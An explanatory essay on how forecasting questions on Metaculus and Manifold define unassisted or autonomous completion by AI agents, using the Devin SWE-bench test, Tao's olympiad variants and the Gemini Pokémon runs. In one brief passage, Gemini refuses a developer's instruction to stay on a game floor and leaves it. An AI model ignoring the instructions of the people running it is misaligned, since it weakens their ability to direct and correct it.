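# Defining unassisted completion in forecasting questions about AI agents

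## How forecasting questions about AI agents are written and settled

A forecasting question asks about a future event precisely enough that people can agree afterward whether it happened. Forecasters give probabilities while the question is open. Once the outcome is clear, the question *resolves* to YES or NO, a number, or a date. Many of these questions concern AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. A good share of the questions about agents include a condition such as "autonomously", "without human help" or "unassisted". Even if an agent finishes a video game or proves a theorem before the deadline, forecasters can still disagree about whether it met the condition.

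The *resolution criteria* are the written rules that determine how a question resolves. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two people carefully read the criteria and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also becomes less useful, because it averages answers to two different questions. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. A better question would be what score the country will get in a named report on political freedom in a named year.

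### Who resolves a question on Metaculus and on Manifold

On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities directly, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Any user can propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish and edit them first. As of October 2025, only the platform's administrators can resolve a public question, and Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells authors not to reserve that power for themselves or give it to another community member. The guide also rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. A claim about an AI agent could take much longer, because checking whether someone helped the system might mean reading days of logs. For the few questions it expects to matter most, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual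 or group named in the criteria to decide the outcome.

Administrators can also issue a *clarification*, a ruling made after a question has opened on how they will read its criteria. They prefer to do this early, or where the criteria contradict each other, because a late change of meaning harms people who forecast on the old one. They can correct a wrong resolution, and they can annul a question, which cancels it without scoring anyone. Some pages on the site work differently. In early 2025, Metaculus hosted about 40 "Communities" run by volunteers. In an earlier experiment with "minitaculuses", it let volunteer curators resolve their own questions at will, with scores that did not count toward the main leaderboards.

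Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, called mana. Traders buy shares in an outcome. Each correct share pays one mana, so a price of 0.60 implies a probability of about 60%. Anyone can open a market. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, the person who opened a market also resolves it and "is free to use their judgment", and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. Only a moderator or staff member can cancel a market and return the bets (an N/A resolution).

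Manifold's undated instructions for moderators give a clearer idea of how exceptional those circumstances have to be. If everyone agrees that a resolution contradicts the criteria, a moderator may correct it. If the creator's reading is defensible, even weakly, the moderator may comment but must leave the resolution alone. Suspected fraud is handled separately. When the criteria are unclear and the creator cannot be reached, three moderators must all agree on a reading, or the market resolves to N/A. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify vague criteria and should not exploit technicalities on their own markets. Many of their rulings first appear as comments, and an AI tool turns some of these into dated updates in the market's description. One creator opened a market, *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*, on how often the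 tool would do this.

The difference between Manifold and Metaculus matters a good deal for a word like "autonomously". A Manifold trader is partly forecasting how one particular person will read the word, and any defensible reading will probably stand. A Metaculus forecaster must predict how administrators will read the text. Reviewing questions in advance does not remove the ambiguity, and it adds work. In *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant noted that many Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously. The discussion also included a complaint that Metaculus's long criteria take more time to write and understand.

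### Models, agents and runs

A *model* is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or press a button. *Scaffolding*, also called a harness, is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that lets a model act. A model and its scaffolding together make an *agent*. A *run* is one continuous attempt by an agent at a task, from start to finish.

A simple test from March 2024 shows the parts of a definition of unassisted completion. Cognition tried its coding agent Devin on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, with automatic tests that check whether a change to the code fixes the problem. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), each run began with one standard prompt containing the problem report, along with a copy of the project's code. Devin then looked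 through the files, made edits, ran tests and corrected its own errors. Nobody gave it further input, and the run ended when Devin stopped or after 45 minutes. Devin fixed 79 of 570 problems, or 13.86%, a score that is now long out of date.

Most people would call those runs unassisted. Before the runs, however, Cognition's staff had built the scaffolding, written the prompt, installed the software each project needed, and deleted the later history of the code so that Devin could not look up the real fix. Whether this preparation counts as help depends on the question someone is asking.

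SWE-bench itself used "unassisted" in a much narrower sense. In the unassisted version, a separate search program picked the files for the model to edit, while the "assisted" version gave the model the correct files. The best earlier scores were 1.96% unassisted and 4.80% assisted. Someone on Manifold then used the term in a market title, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*, which gave 1.96% as the state of the art. A second market, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, started from 4.80%. A trader who read "without any assistance" in its ordinary sense would have imagined a stricter condition than the one behind the 1.96% score. Cognition pointed out that neither version was strictly comparable to an agent that can browse all the files itself.

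A benchmark score may also reflect the scaffolding around a model as well as the model itself. The top systems on SWE-bench have used very different scaffolding, from simple loops to set-ups that make several attempts and review them. To compare the models alone, SWE-bench introduced a separate ranking that runs each one in the same minimal agent. This ranking became the default view for Verified, the benchmark's human-filtered subset of 500 problems. A forecasting question about "an AI system" can therefore have a different answer from one about "a model" on the same day.

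### Why the word does not settle the question

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, lists "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge" as terms too ambiguous to use safely. "Autonomously" has the same problem. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes two relevant tests. The first is whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. The second is whether the resolution depends on somebody using particular words, which the checklist discourages unless the words are formal or well defined. A question that resolved YES because a company had described its agent as autonomous would fail the second test, since forecasters would be predicting the wording of a press release.

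Synonyms for "unassisted" are no clearer. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* on SWE-bench Verified requires a "fully automated AI system", sets no limit on computing power, and accepts a paper or a credible public leaderboard as proof. A forecaster cannot tell from these criteria whether a person may restart a crashed run, or rewrite the prompt after a bad first attempt and try again.

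### Tao's changes to an olympiad

The mathematician Terence Tao argued in July 2025 that an AI system's capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets and with how people report the result. People tend instead to treat a task as either within the reach of current AI or beyond it. Tao made the argument on the weekend when OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

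Tao used the olympiad as his illustration. Each country sends six high-school students and a team leader. On each of two days, the students have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper, and they may not talk to one another or to the leader. Tao then listed seven changes to this format, and the students still write the solutions under all of them.

The first is extra time. Students get several days for each problem, so they can try approaches that usually fail and check their work. Tao adds a science-fiction version in which the exam still lasts four and a half hours, but the leader puts the students in an expensive machine where months or years pass for them. Computing is somewhat like that machine because a company can run a great many processors at once. A time limit is therefore a poor measure of how much work went into the answer.

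Next, the leader rewrites the problems before the exam in a form that the students find easier. Problems are also rewritten for AI systems that work in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The mathematician Emily Riehl observes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025) that the 2025 problems had to be written to suit those systems' limitations. Rewriting may be clerical, but it may also give away part of the solution, for instance if the original asks for an unknown number and the new version asks only for a proof that the number is 12.

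Tao also lets the students use calculators, algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks and the internet. These tools help by very different amounts. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips, while a search engine can find a complete solution if somebody has posted one. He then lets the six students work together on one problem and share partial progress and dead ends. Any success is now the team's, so it makes little sense to compare it with the score of a student who worked alone.

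Steering comes closest to what most people mean by help. The leader points the students toward promising approaches and steps in when one spends too long on an idea the leader knows is unlikely to work. Choosing an approach is a large part of what an olympiad problem tests, so a few words from the leader can help more than days of extra time.

In another variant, each student hands a solution to the leader, who submits only the best. Suppose that each of the six students has a 20% chance of solving a given problem, that they work independently, and that the leader can always recognize a correct solution. The team then has a 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, chance of submitting a correct solution, although no student has become better at mathematics. Riehl makes the same point about AI systems that generate several solutions and choose among them, a method called "best-of-n". In those systems, though,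 the model chooses, and it can choose wrongly. Whether a person or the model picks the answer ought to matter to anyone writing a question about autonomy.

If no student finds a satisfactory solution, the leader withdraws the team and nobody hears that it took part. If ten teams each have a 20% chance of success, on average two succeed and announce it while eight say nothing, so the public sees two successes in two known attempts. A question that asks only whether *any* system will succeed by a certain date can still resolve correctly on this record. But anyone who uses the record to estimate how reliable these systems are, or how the next one will do, will be badly misled.

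Tao concluded that students who could not reliably win a bronze medal under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these formats. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI and people, unless the test follows a controlled method that the competing teams did not choose.

The advantages only partly explain the results, since most teenagers with a week per problem and five friends to consult would still score close to zero on an olympiad. Some changes on the list are also legitimate. If a question is meant to measure what AI can do in practice, running a hundred copies at once may be how people will use it. Question writers can allow any of these changes, but they have to specify which ones.

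### Five things a question has to fix

Tao's list and Cognition's preparations for its test point to five matters that the word "autonomously" leaves open.

An *intervention* is anything a person does to the system or the task while a run is under way. Steering the system counts, and so do restarting a crashed program, approving a command and typing "continue". A question's criteria need to specify which interventions are acceptable.

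People may prepare rewritten problems, tools and scaffolding before a run. The same model might work inside a general-purpose agent or inside one that engineers designed around a single video game, and in either case nobody intervenes during the run.

A *hint* is information from a person about the solution to a particular task, and it can be given before the run starts. In a separate experiment, Cognition gave Devin the problem report along with the final tests its code had to pass. The success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100, again with no human input during the run. One test required an error message with exact wording that Devin could not have known otherwise. A system's training data can also contain answers, and Cognition acknowledged that Devin's underlying models would have been trained on code from the popular projects that the tasks came from.

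**The budget** is the limit on time, computation, money and number of attempts. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* by the end of 2025, which copies a question from a survey by the group AI Digest, is unusually careful about these limits. The system's computation may not cost more than a human's wages for the same task. The criteria also rule out "pass@k", in which a program grades k answers automatically and counts the best one, because a working engineer does not have the hidden tests to check against. They allow scaffolding, provide for adjusting scores if the answers leaked into training, and name AI Digest as the source. They do not cover human input during a run. This omission may not matter for a benchmark that software administers from start to finish, but in a question about a month-long research project it would probably be the first thing traders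 disputed.

The **resolver** is the person, panel, company or named source that applies the criteria. Silent withdrawal is a problem for the resolver, because an outsider can count the failures only by knowing about the attempts in advance. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose method had not been made public beforehand, and *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's event, called for public test conditions under an arbiter from outside the AI companies. Riehl quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could not validate how much computation the AI systems had used or whether people had been involved.

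### Could do it, did do it, was allowed to

Even with all five fixed, "autonomous" can refer to an ability, an event or a permission.

Expert surveys usually ask what AI will be able to do. Both *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) define high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines" can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, even if nobody has used such a machine. The later survey tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

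Most questions on Metaculus and Manifold ask whether some system did a particular thing by a given date. The answer can be NO because AI was not good enough, or because nobody spent the money to find out. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* tried to cover both cases. It allowed any amount of scaffolding. If no system had beaten the community's forecasts by the deadline, and no negative result had come out in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to the creator's own probability that an existing system *could* have done it. The creator promised not to bet, and later proposed clarifying that "could" meant with one engineer given four months to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data) and build scaffolding for it. One trader bought NO on the grounds that the feat was possible in principle but might not happen in practice, which is a good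 reason to bet NO on an event but was closer to a reason to buy YES under this market's fallback rule.

Permission to work alone is a separate matter, and it depends more on the people in charge than on the system. A bank may require a clerk to sign off on every refund even if its agent handles them without error, while a hobbyist may let a much worse agent manage an email account without approval. If the clerk approves 500 refunds in a row without changes, the agent could very likely have done the job alone, though it did not have permission to. Whether it *did* do the job alone depends on whether the question's criteria count clicking "approve" as an intervention.

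## How much human prompting and correction is allowed during a run

People intervene in five ways while an agent works. Approving a step means reading what the agent proposes and allowing or stopping it. Running an errand means doing something the system has no legal or physical means of doing, such as signing a lease. Making a repair means fixing a fault in the software around the model, for instance by restarting a crashed program. Correcting a mistake means telling the agent that one of its actions or assumptions is wrong. Steering means pointing the agent toward a solution, as the team leader did in Tao's version of the olympiad.

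These categories overlap. Someone who rejects a plan also tells the agent that the plan contains a mistake, and a developer can aim a "repair" at the one obstacle blocking the agent. Most of the disputes below began over cases that could fit more than one category.

### Approvals and errands

Twice a year, the Manifold user ajc rebalances a retirement account at the investment company Vanguard, moving money among five index funds to restore fixed proportions. Manifold's *Will I automate Vanguard rebalancing with an AI agent by 2026?* resolves YES if an agent does this at least once, in the real account, by December 31, 2026. The agent must log in with stored credentials, pause while ajc enters a security code, read the holdings and propose trades. It must then get ajc's approval for the plan, and again for each trade before submitting it. Apart from entering the code and giving approvals,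 ajc may not do any manual navigation or data entry. A successful run could therefore include seven required interventions (one security code, one plan approval and five trade approvals). Traders put the chance at 34% in May 2026.

Approvals can raise an agent's success rate considerably if the person is free to say no. An agent that gets each of five trades right 90% of the time, independently, will get all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If ajc catches every wrong trade and the agent may retry each one once, the success rate rises to 99% per trade and about 95% for all five. The criteria don't specify whether a rejected trade ends the attempt.

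Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million…”* (2024) concerns an AI that starts with $100,000 and has a few months to make the money on a retail web platform, before January 1, 2030. The headline sets a stake, a target and a deadline, but no limit on human help. In a 2025 snapshot, the community forecast was 17.8%, with a range of 8% to 61%.

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), then chief executive of Inflection AI, proposed replacing Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, with "minimal oversight". A human could still give approval at "various points", open a bank account and sign documents. Corrections and steering seem to conflict with Suleyman's condition that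 the AI do all the work. However, a forecaster who had read only the headline might accept a business whose owner redirected the agent every week.

Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* turned Suleyman's article into written criteria, with a 12-month period and an August 2026 deadline. The AI may hire a designer, but it has to decide whether the design is good enough, or at least approve how others decide. The owners may carry out acts that the law reserves for humans. These criteria are probably stricter than Suleyman intended. They require the AI to be the "final decision-maker", which it no longer is if an owner can veto a product, so a human approval that the article allows could disqualify the run.

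Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, banned "direct human intervention" but still let people do some tasks for the AI. The AI starts with an internet connection and at most $100. A trader asked whether a person could sign contracts where the law requires it, and to what extent the AI could hire people for physical work. The creator replied "Yes", which allowed a person to sign the contracts but didn't specify how much hiring was allowed.

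The MIT Mystery Hunt is a puzzle competition that teams play over a January weekend, partly online and partly on foot around the MIT campus. The Manifold question *Will a team consisting primarily of ML models complete MIT Mystery Hunt* by 2030 allows up to five human helpers for data entry and in-person tasks. The machine-learning model must contribute at least 80% of the non-trivial puzzle answers. Helpers may do physical tasks without a command from the model at every step, and may switch on a camera or microphone for it, but they may not solve ordinary web-based puzzles. The creator, MoyaChen, later added that helpers may not choose which model gets which puzzle. Giving a logic grid to a model that specializes in logic grids can be substantial help, because recognizing the type of puzzle can be a large part of solving it.

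One trader, Marnix, thought that five people would be too few however good the AI was. Marnix had played on a fairly small team, with about 15 people on campus and 30 to 40 elsewhere, and pointed out that helpers have to sleep and that the campus is big. MoyaChen agreed and considered three changes: excluding puzzles that need more than five people from the 80% calculation, allowing more helpers if the model clearly gave all the directions, or lowering 80% to 70%. But the number of helpers is a poor measure of how much they contributed to the answers. A limit of five would rule out a sixth person who only carries a box across campus, yet allow one of the five to help a lot with the puzzles. Traders put this market at 30% in May 2026.

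### Two rules for Pokémon

No one has to sign anything in a video game, so arguments about human help there concern repairs, corrections and steering. In the spring of 2025, several developers streamed language models playing Pokémon Red or Pokémon Blue, two almost identical games in which the player explores a map, solves puzzles and wins battles to become champion.

Steve Sokolowski ran Manifold's *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer*, a market on when a model would first finish either game. Under a clarification of April 11, 2025, a run is disqualified if a human ever presses the game's buttons or directly tells the model to take a specific action. The developer may change settings and prompts during a run, and Sokolowski gave the example of telling the model to use eight memory files instead of four. The same version of the model must play from start to finish.

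In Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, a user named Sketchy barred "assistance or steering mid-game", meaning help with the particular thing the model is stuck on. Sketchy allowed general improvements midway, provided that the model should then be able to complete the game from end to end without further changes. A clarification in March 2025 repeated that adjustments may not hint at specific obstacles.

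Sokolowski's rule depends on the form of an intervention, while Sketchy's depends on its purpose. Someone applying Sokolowski's rule could settle most cases from a log of button presses and messages. Someone applying Sketchy's would also have to judge why the developer made each change.

### The first Gemini run of Pokémon Blue

On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. Zhang built the scaffolding in public and changed it as difficulties came up. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) calls this the development run. Gemini became champion on May 2, after 813 hours.

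Viewers asked whether Zhang's frequent interventions were cheating. On the stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang answered that they improved Gemini's general decision-making and were never specific hints, with one exception. The player has to get through the Rocket Hideout and needs a Lift Key to use its elevator. An enemy there, a Rocket Grunt, drops the key only after the player beats him in battle and then talks to him again. Zhang told Gemini that it had to talk to him twice, and described this as making up for a bug that the game's developers fixed in a later version, Pokémon Yellow.

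A trader on Sokolowski's market quoted the passage and suggested that the tip might invalidate the run. Sokolowski asked what others thought and called it "a really fine line", because a human who did not know about the bug might never have got past that point either.

The bug is a weaker excuse than it sounds. TCRF's *Bugs:Pokémon Red and Blue*, a page on a wiki about the inner workings of games, describes it as a problem with where the key lands. The Grunt always drops the key on the tile to his left, even if the player is standing there. Yellow fixed this by having the key drop as soon as the battle ends, which also removed the second conversation. Every Red and Blue player had to talk to the Grunt again, and the bug didn't stop them. A repair would have changed the game to work like Yellow. Zhang instead told Gemini how to get past an obstacle, which is a small hint. It breaks both rules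 if they are read literally, since it names an action and concerns one particular obstacle.

In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw (2025) reported another direct instruction. When Gemini got lost in the same hideout, Zhang told it to stay on floor B3F and solve the maze there, but Gemini refused and left the floor. The instruction gave Gemini no advantage, but Sokolowski's rule covers instructions whether or not the model follows them. On April 14, Zhang added a "pathfinder", a second instance of Gemini that plans routes, and with it Gemini solved the maze.

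Other changes were easier to defend. Zhang edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes across several floors, because it kept inventing details. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* mentions fixes for glitches and limits on the use of escape items. These changes apply in every cave and building in the game, so they fit Sketchy's idea of a general improvement fairly well.

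A change near the end of the run decided the outcome of Sketchy's market. Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, contains four puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. According to the Gemini Team, Gemini had solved two of them alone but was making slow progress on the third and fourth. Zhang then added a "boulder puzzle strategist", another instance of Gemini that worked out the pushes itself, using a prompt that explained how boulders move, what the task was and what form the answer should take.

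On the day Gemini won, Bradshaw commented on the market that the run should not count because Zhang had made too many substantial changes along the way, such as the strategist. Sketchy agreed that it was "significantly over the boundary of mid-game tweaks".

There is a case for allowing the strategist. It was only Gemini with a different prompt, Zhang supplied no solutions, and Gemini had already shown that it could solve such puzzles. According to the Gemini Team, Gemini had even written most of the prompts for the strategist and the pathfinder. But Zhang built the strategist for one kind of puzzle while Gemini was stuck on it, which Sketchy's rule forbids. Sokolowski's rule would probably have allowed it, since Zhang changed the prompts and tools without pressing a button or telling Gemini which boulder to push.

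Sketchy objected more to when the strategist was added than to the strategist itself. In June, Sketchy accepted a second run that had the strategist from the start, and resolved the market YES on the 10th when Gemini won again. Zhang knew to include the strategist only because Gemini had got stuck in the first run.

Software can now do some of what Zhang did by hand. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the human's part in these runs as watching the stream, noticing failures and rewriting the scaffolding. In their newer system, a model does this while the game continues. At regular intervals it reads the recent play, looks for loops, failed tool calls and stalled goals, and edits the agent's prompt, helpers, skills and memory. If the model had added the boulder strategist, Sketchy would have had no human intervention to object to.

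Models have also got better at Pokémon. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that scores its author's AI forecasts, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026, and a month later Claude Fable beat its remake, FireRed, in about 50 hours.

### Counting instructions

A question can instead quantify human help. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* accompanies a $1,000 bet between its creator, who says no, and Geby Jaff, founder of the company Archivara. The question resolves YES if a panel of judges finds that an agent did most of the work on at least 10 of the top 20 AI papers from December 2026. For a paper to count, a human must have given the agent a single high-level goal, and the agent must have done everything from the literature review to the write-up. The human may step in only to "approve, reject, or minimally redirect at natural checkpoints".

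The key test is whether the human's hands-on contribution to the entire project could be condensed into fewer than ten short instructions. In the market creator's example of a YES, a person asks for a study of how a type of model scales on coding tasks and walks away. The agent returns hours later with results and a draft, the person says "also try it on math", and the agent goes back to work. A paper fails if the person went back and forth with the agent dozens of times, debugged alongside it or made substantive decisions at each step, even if the agent did 80% of the typing. In March 2026, traders put the chance of a YES at 11%.

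The number ten is arbitrary, but a rule without a number can change a lot. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt* first ruled that the only human input could be one text prompt, and that the AI had to arrange the hosting and domain. A second update with the same date allowed the creator to set up an account and then give the AI any number of text inputs, as long as the cost stayed around $100, so a person could have dictated the site line by line.

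The table sets out what the six main rules permit. The row for the $1 million question follows Suleyman's article.

| Question | Approving | Errands | Repairs | Corrections | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard rebalancing | Required | Security code only | Not stated | Only by refusing approval | No |
| $1 million | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No, by implication | No, by implication |
| Mystery Hunt | Not stated | Yes, up to five helpers | Device set-up | Not stated | No |
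| Sokolowski's Pokémon market | Not stated | No button presses | Yes | Yes, unless they name a specific action | Only through general prompts |
| Sketchy's Pokémon market | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if general | Yes, if general | No |
| AI research bet | Yes | Not stated | Fewer than ten instructions in all, and no joint debugging | Same limit | Same limit, and only minimal |

### One log under three rules

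Suppose an agent plays a game like Pokémon for 300 hours, and its developer keeps an honest log with four entries. The ten-instruction limit comes from a bet about research papers, but it is easy enough to apply to a game.

| Entry in the log | Sokolowski's rule | Sketchy's rule | Fewer than ten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 20: the program crashes. The developer restarts it and presses A once to load the saved game. | Out | Fine | Fine, no instruction |
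| Hours 70 to 200: the developer sends twelve different general reminders, such as "keep your notes shorter". | Fine | Fine | Out |
| Hour 210: the agent is stuck in an ice cave. The developer adds a helper with a prompt on how sliding works. | Fine | Out | Fine, one instruction |
| Hour 260: the developer writes, "The guard is bugged. Speak to him again and he will move." | Out, unless the bug excuses it | Out | Fine, one instruction |

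The full log fails under all three rules, but for different reasons. If the developer had never sent the reminders, the run would have only two instructions, so it would pass the ten-instruction test but still fail the other two rules. If the log contained only the crash and the reminders, the run would pass Sketchy's rule but fail the other two.

Some of these verdicts look wrong. Sokolowski's rule ends the run if someone presses A to load a saved game, which gives the agent no information about how to win, but it allows twelve reminders that may have changed how the agent plays. Sketchy's rule handles both cases sensibly but depends on the developer's motive. If the developer wrote "keep your notes shorter" because the agent's notes had filled up with details about one cave, a trader could argue that even this was help with an obstacle.

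### One sentence can carry the whole idea

A deeper problem with the ten-instruction rule is that instructions differ enormously in how much they give away. For example, one boulder puzzle in Victory Road is hard because nearby exits and other puzzles look like the way forward. According to the Gemini Team, the player has to ignore them and push the boulder in the upper right to the switch in the upper left. A developer could have typed that in one short sentence, using one of nine instructions and removing most of the puzzle's difficulty.

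The effect is stronger in mathematics. A solver asked whether 31 dominoes can cover an uncolored chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed could try arrangements for hours. The hint "Color the squares" supplies nearly the whole proof. Each domino must cover one black square and one white square, but opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other, and no arrangement can work. Typing "continue" fifty times would exceed the message limit while contributing nothing to the proof.

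The bet's criteria only partly prevent this. They exclude a human who makes substantive decisions "at each step", but could allow one who makes a single decisive suggestion. They also require judges to consider what the human's contribution could be condensed into. This helps when a human types "continue" fifty times, since that might condense into one instruction, but it also means two judges could reach different counts from the same log.

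Outsiders often have no log of the run. Planned Obsolescence discusses simple story games that sellers advertise as almost entirely the work of AI, and suggests that most took more human iteration than a one-paragraph prompt.

Counting prompts and corrections measures how much of a person's attention a project takes. That may be nearly all that matters to someone asking whether agents save labor, but judging whether an agent can make a discovery requires reading the instructions, including the opening one. The bet's example of a high-level goal is "Can narrow finetuning produce broadly misaligned LLMs?", which asks whether training a language model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general. That question already includes the cause to test and the surprising effect to look for. An agent that starts from it therefore has a good part of the hypothesis already, although the criteria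 require the agent to do "hypothesis formation" by itself.

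## Whether custom scaffolding counts as help

A run can finish without human intervention and still depend on weeks of a programmer's work. Joel Zhang's second run of Gemini on Pokémon Blue is an example. Zhang had promised not to intervene, so traders on Sketchy's market argued instead about the software around the model.

### What the software does between button presses

The game ran in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, the stream's information page, describes the run as a loop. The scaffolding took a screenshot, laid a grid over it, and read the emulator's memory for facts such as the player's position, the team's condition and the map's details. It sent all of this to Gemini, which replied with a decision. The scaffolding then turned the reply into a button press, waited for the game to update, and started again.

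Reading the memory helped a lot because models at the time were bad at seeing pixel graphics. A doorway can look like a patch of wall in a screenshot, but in the game's memory it is a "warp", a tile that moves the player somewhere else. The scaffolding gave Gemini this information as text. For part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model played about as well. Gemini was mostly playing from a written description that ordinary code had prepared.

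The code also kept a map of every tile Gemini had seen and worked out which tiles the player could currently reach. Gemini's messages included a text version of this map, updated as Gemini explored.

Roughly every 100 actions, the scaffolding replaced the older messages with a summary. This saved money and probably improved the play, because Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its input grew well past 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

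Finally, Gemini could get help from other copies of itself, each with its own prompt. These included the boulder strategist and the pathfinder from the first run, as well as "Guidance Gemini", which criticized the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. The pathfinder typically imitated breadth-first search, which lists every tile one step from the start, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. A conventional program can do this instantly and without mistakes, but Gemini had to do it by reasoning.

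The rival stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, had most of the same parts. Its developer, David Hershey of Anthropic, gave Claude a pathfinder written in ordinary code. Claude named a tile on the current screen, and the tool walked the player there. Bradshaw reported in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that without a refined set of tools like these, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins.

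### The dispute over the second run

Sketchy's criteria on Manifold allowed only "minimal non-LLM programmatic assistance", meaning a little help from ordinary code. Sketchy judged this by comparison with Claude's pathfinder, which he or she thought was already "a little bit cheating"; something roughly twice as bad might not count. The criteria also banned training a model specifically on Pokémon or on video games, but allowed custom prompts, knowledge files and any number of attempts.

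Zhang launched the second run on May 17, 2025, then restarted it on May 22 so that viewers could watch it alongside a new version of Claude. Gemini started with a blank memory. Zhang would step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and would then fix the problem and start the run over. But Bradshaw told the market that Zhang made two small changes without a restart. Neither gave Gemini any idea of how to win. One made the navigator wait for a moving character to get out of the way, and the other fixed a bug that made the scaffolding treat some trees as impassable.

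The trader jack first objected to the boulder strategist, whose prompt contained fairly specific instructions on how to reason about gates and switches. Sketchy also thought it was the worst part of the set-up, but had never banned game-specific prompts and argued that "it's still LLMs making the decisions". Sketchy added that a conventional program for solving boulder puzzles would have been different.

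jack admitted to having read the rule as a limit on help in general, and turned to the map, which *was* conventional code. Claude's pathfinder worked only within the visible screen, whereas Gemini had a record of the whole explored area. Claude also kept trying to walk through things that looked like gates, a mistake that Gemini's scaffolding helped it avoid.

Bradshaw defended the map on two grounds. First, it filled in only as Gemini explored, so it was arguably a knowledge file, which the criteria allowed. Second, Claude and OpenAI's o3 were getting the same sort of information from the game's memory in a less polished form, so a market inspired by Claude's stream had to accept this class of scaffolding. The second argument is weaker because Sketchy's rule was about *how much* the code helped, and two systems of the same class can easily differ in that by more than a factor of two.

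On June 4, Sketchy ruled that the run would count as it stood, but called it "on the edge" and said they would be skeptical of any additional help.

Gemini then won again in about 406 hours, half the time of the first run. Bradshaw passed on an objection from MrCheeze, a Discord user who thought the map was more like 100 times as much help as Claude's navigator. MrCheeze's example was the Safari Zone, an area with a step limit. Semi-random wandering will never get through it, and MrCheeze didn't believe any of the models could move cleanly enough without the explored map. Bradshaw thought Claude might manage by writing down the paths it had tried, and noted that o3 had already got through. But o3 also had a mapping tool, so its success fits MrCheeze's argument at least as well as Bradshaw's.

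By this point a trader named AhronMaline had bet based on the June 4 ruling and argued that it was too late to reconsider. Sketchy resolved the market YES on June 10, reasoning that Gemini had driven the run sufficiently by itself, but acknowledged that some people might consider the map too much help.

"Twice as bad" and "100 times" don't specify a unit, which could be lines of code, hours saved, or the change in the chance of finishing. If Gemini 2.5 Pro could never have crossed the Safari Zone without the map, then by the last measure the map helped infinitely more than a tool that only saved time. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a LessWrong post from 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got through the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps by taking careful notes and searching methodically. A good enough model therefore doesn't need Gemini's map, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have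 needed it.

### Why the boulder strategist counted the second time

It makes sense to bar the strategist when Zhang added it mid-run and accept it when it was there from the start. A developer who changes the software during a run is responding to whatever has just gone wrong, and nobody knows how many more changes the system would need. If the software stays fixed, the system has to handle everything from the first town to the last battle.

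But Pokémon Blue has the same caves and puzzles every time, and Sketchy's criteria allowed unlimited attempts. A developer could run the game until the model got stuck, add a helper for that obstacle, start over, and repeat this until one run finished without intervention. Zhang's plan to fix the software and restart if Gemini got completely stuck would have worked the same way. A run that follows the timing rule therefore shows that the finished system can play by itself, but the rule puts almost no limit on how much a person figured out beforehand.

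### Part of the system, or human work in disguise

Many engineers would find it odd to call scaffolding "help". *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides a harness into three procedures: selecting what the model sees, carrying out its actions, and deciding when the attempt is over. Any test of a model as an agent involves someone's choices about all three. Zhang defended the map similarly, arguing that human players build a map in their heads and that the software made up for language models not yet being able to do this independently.

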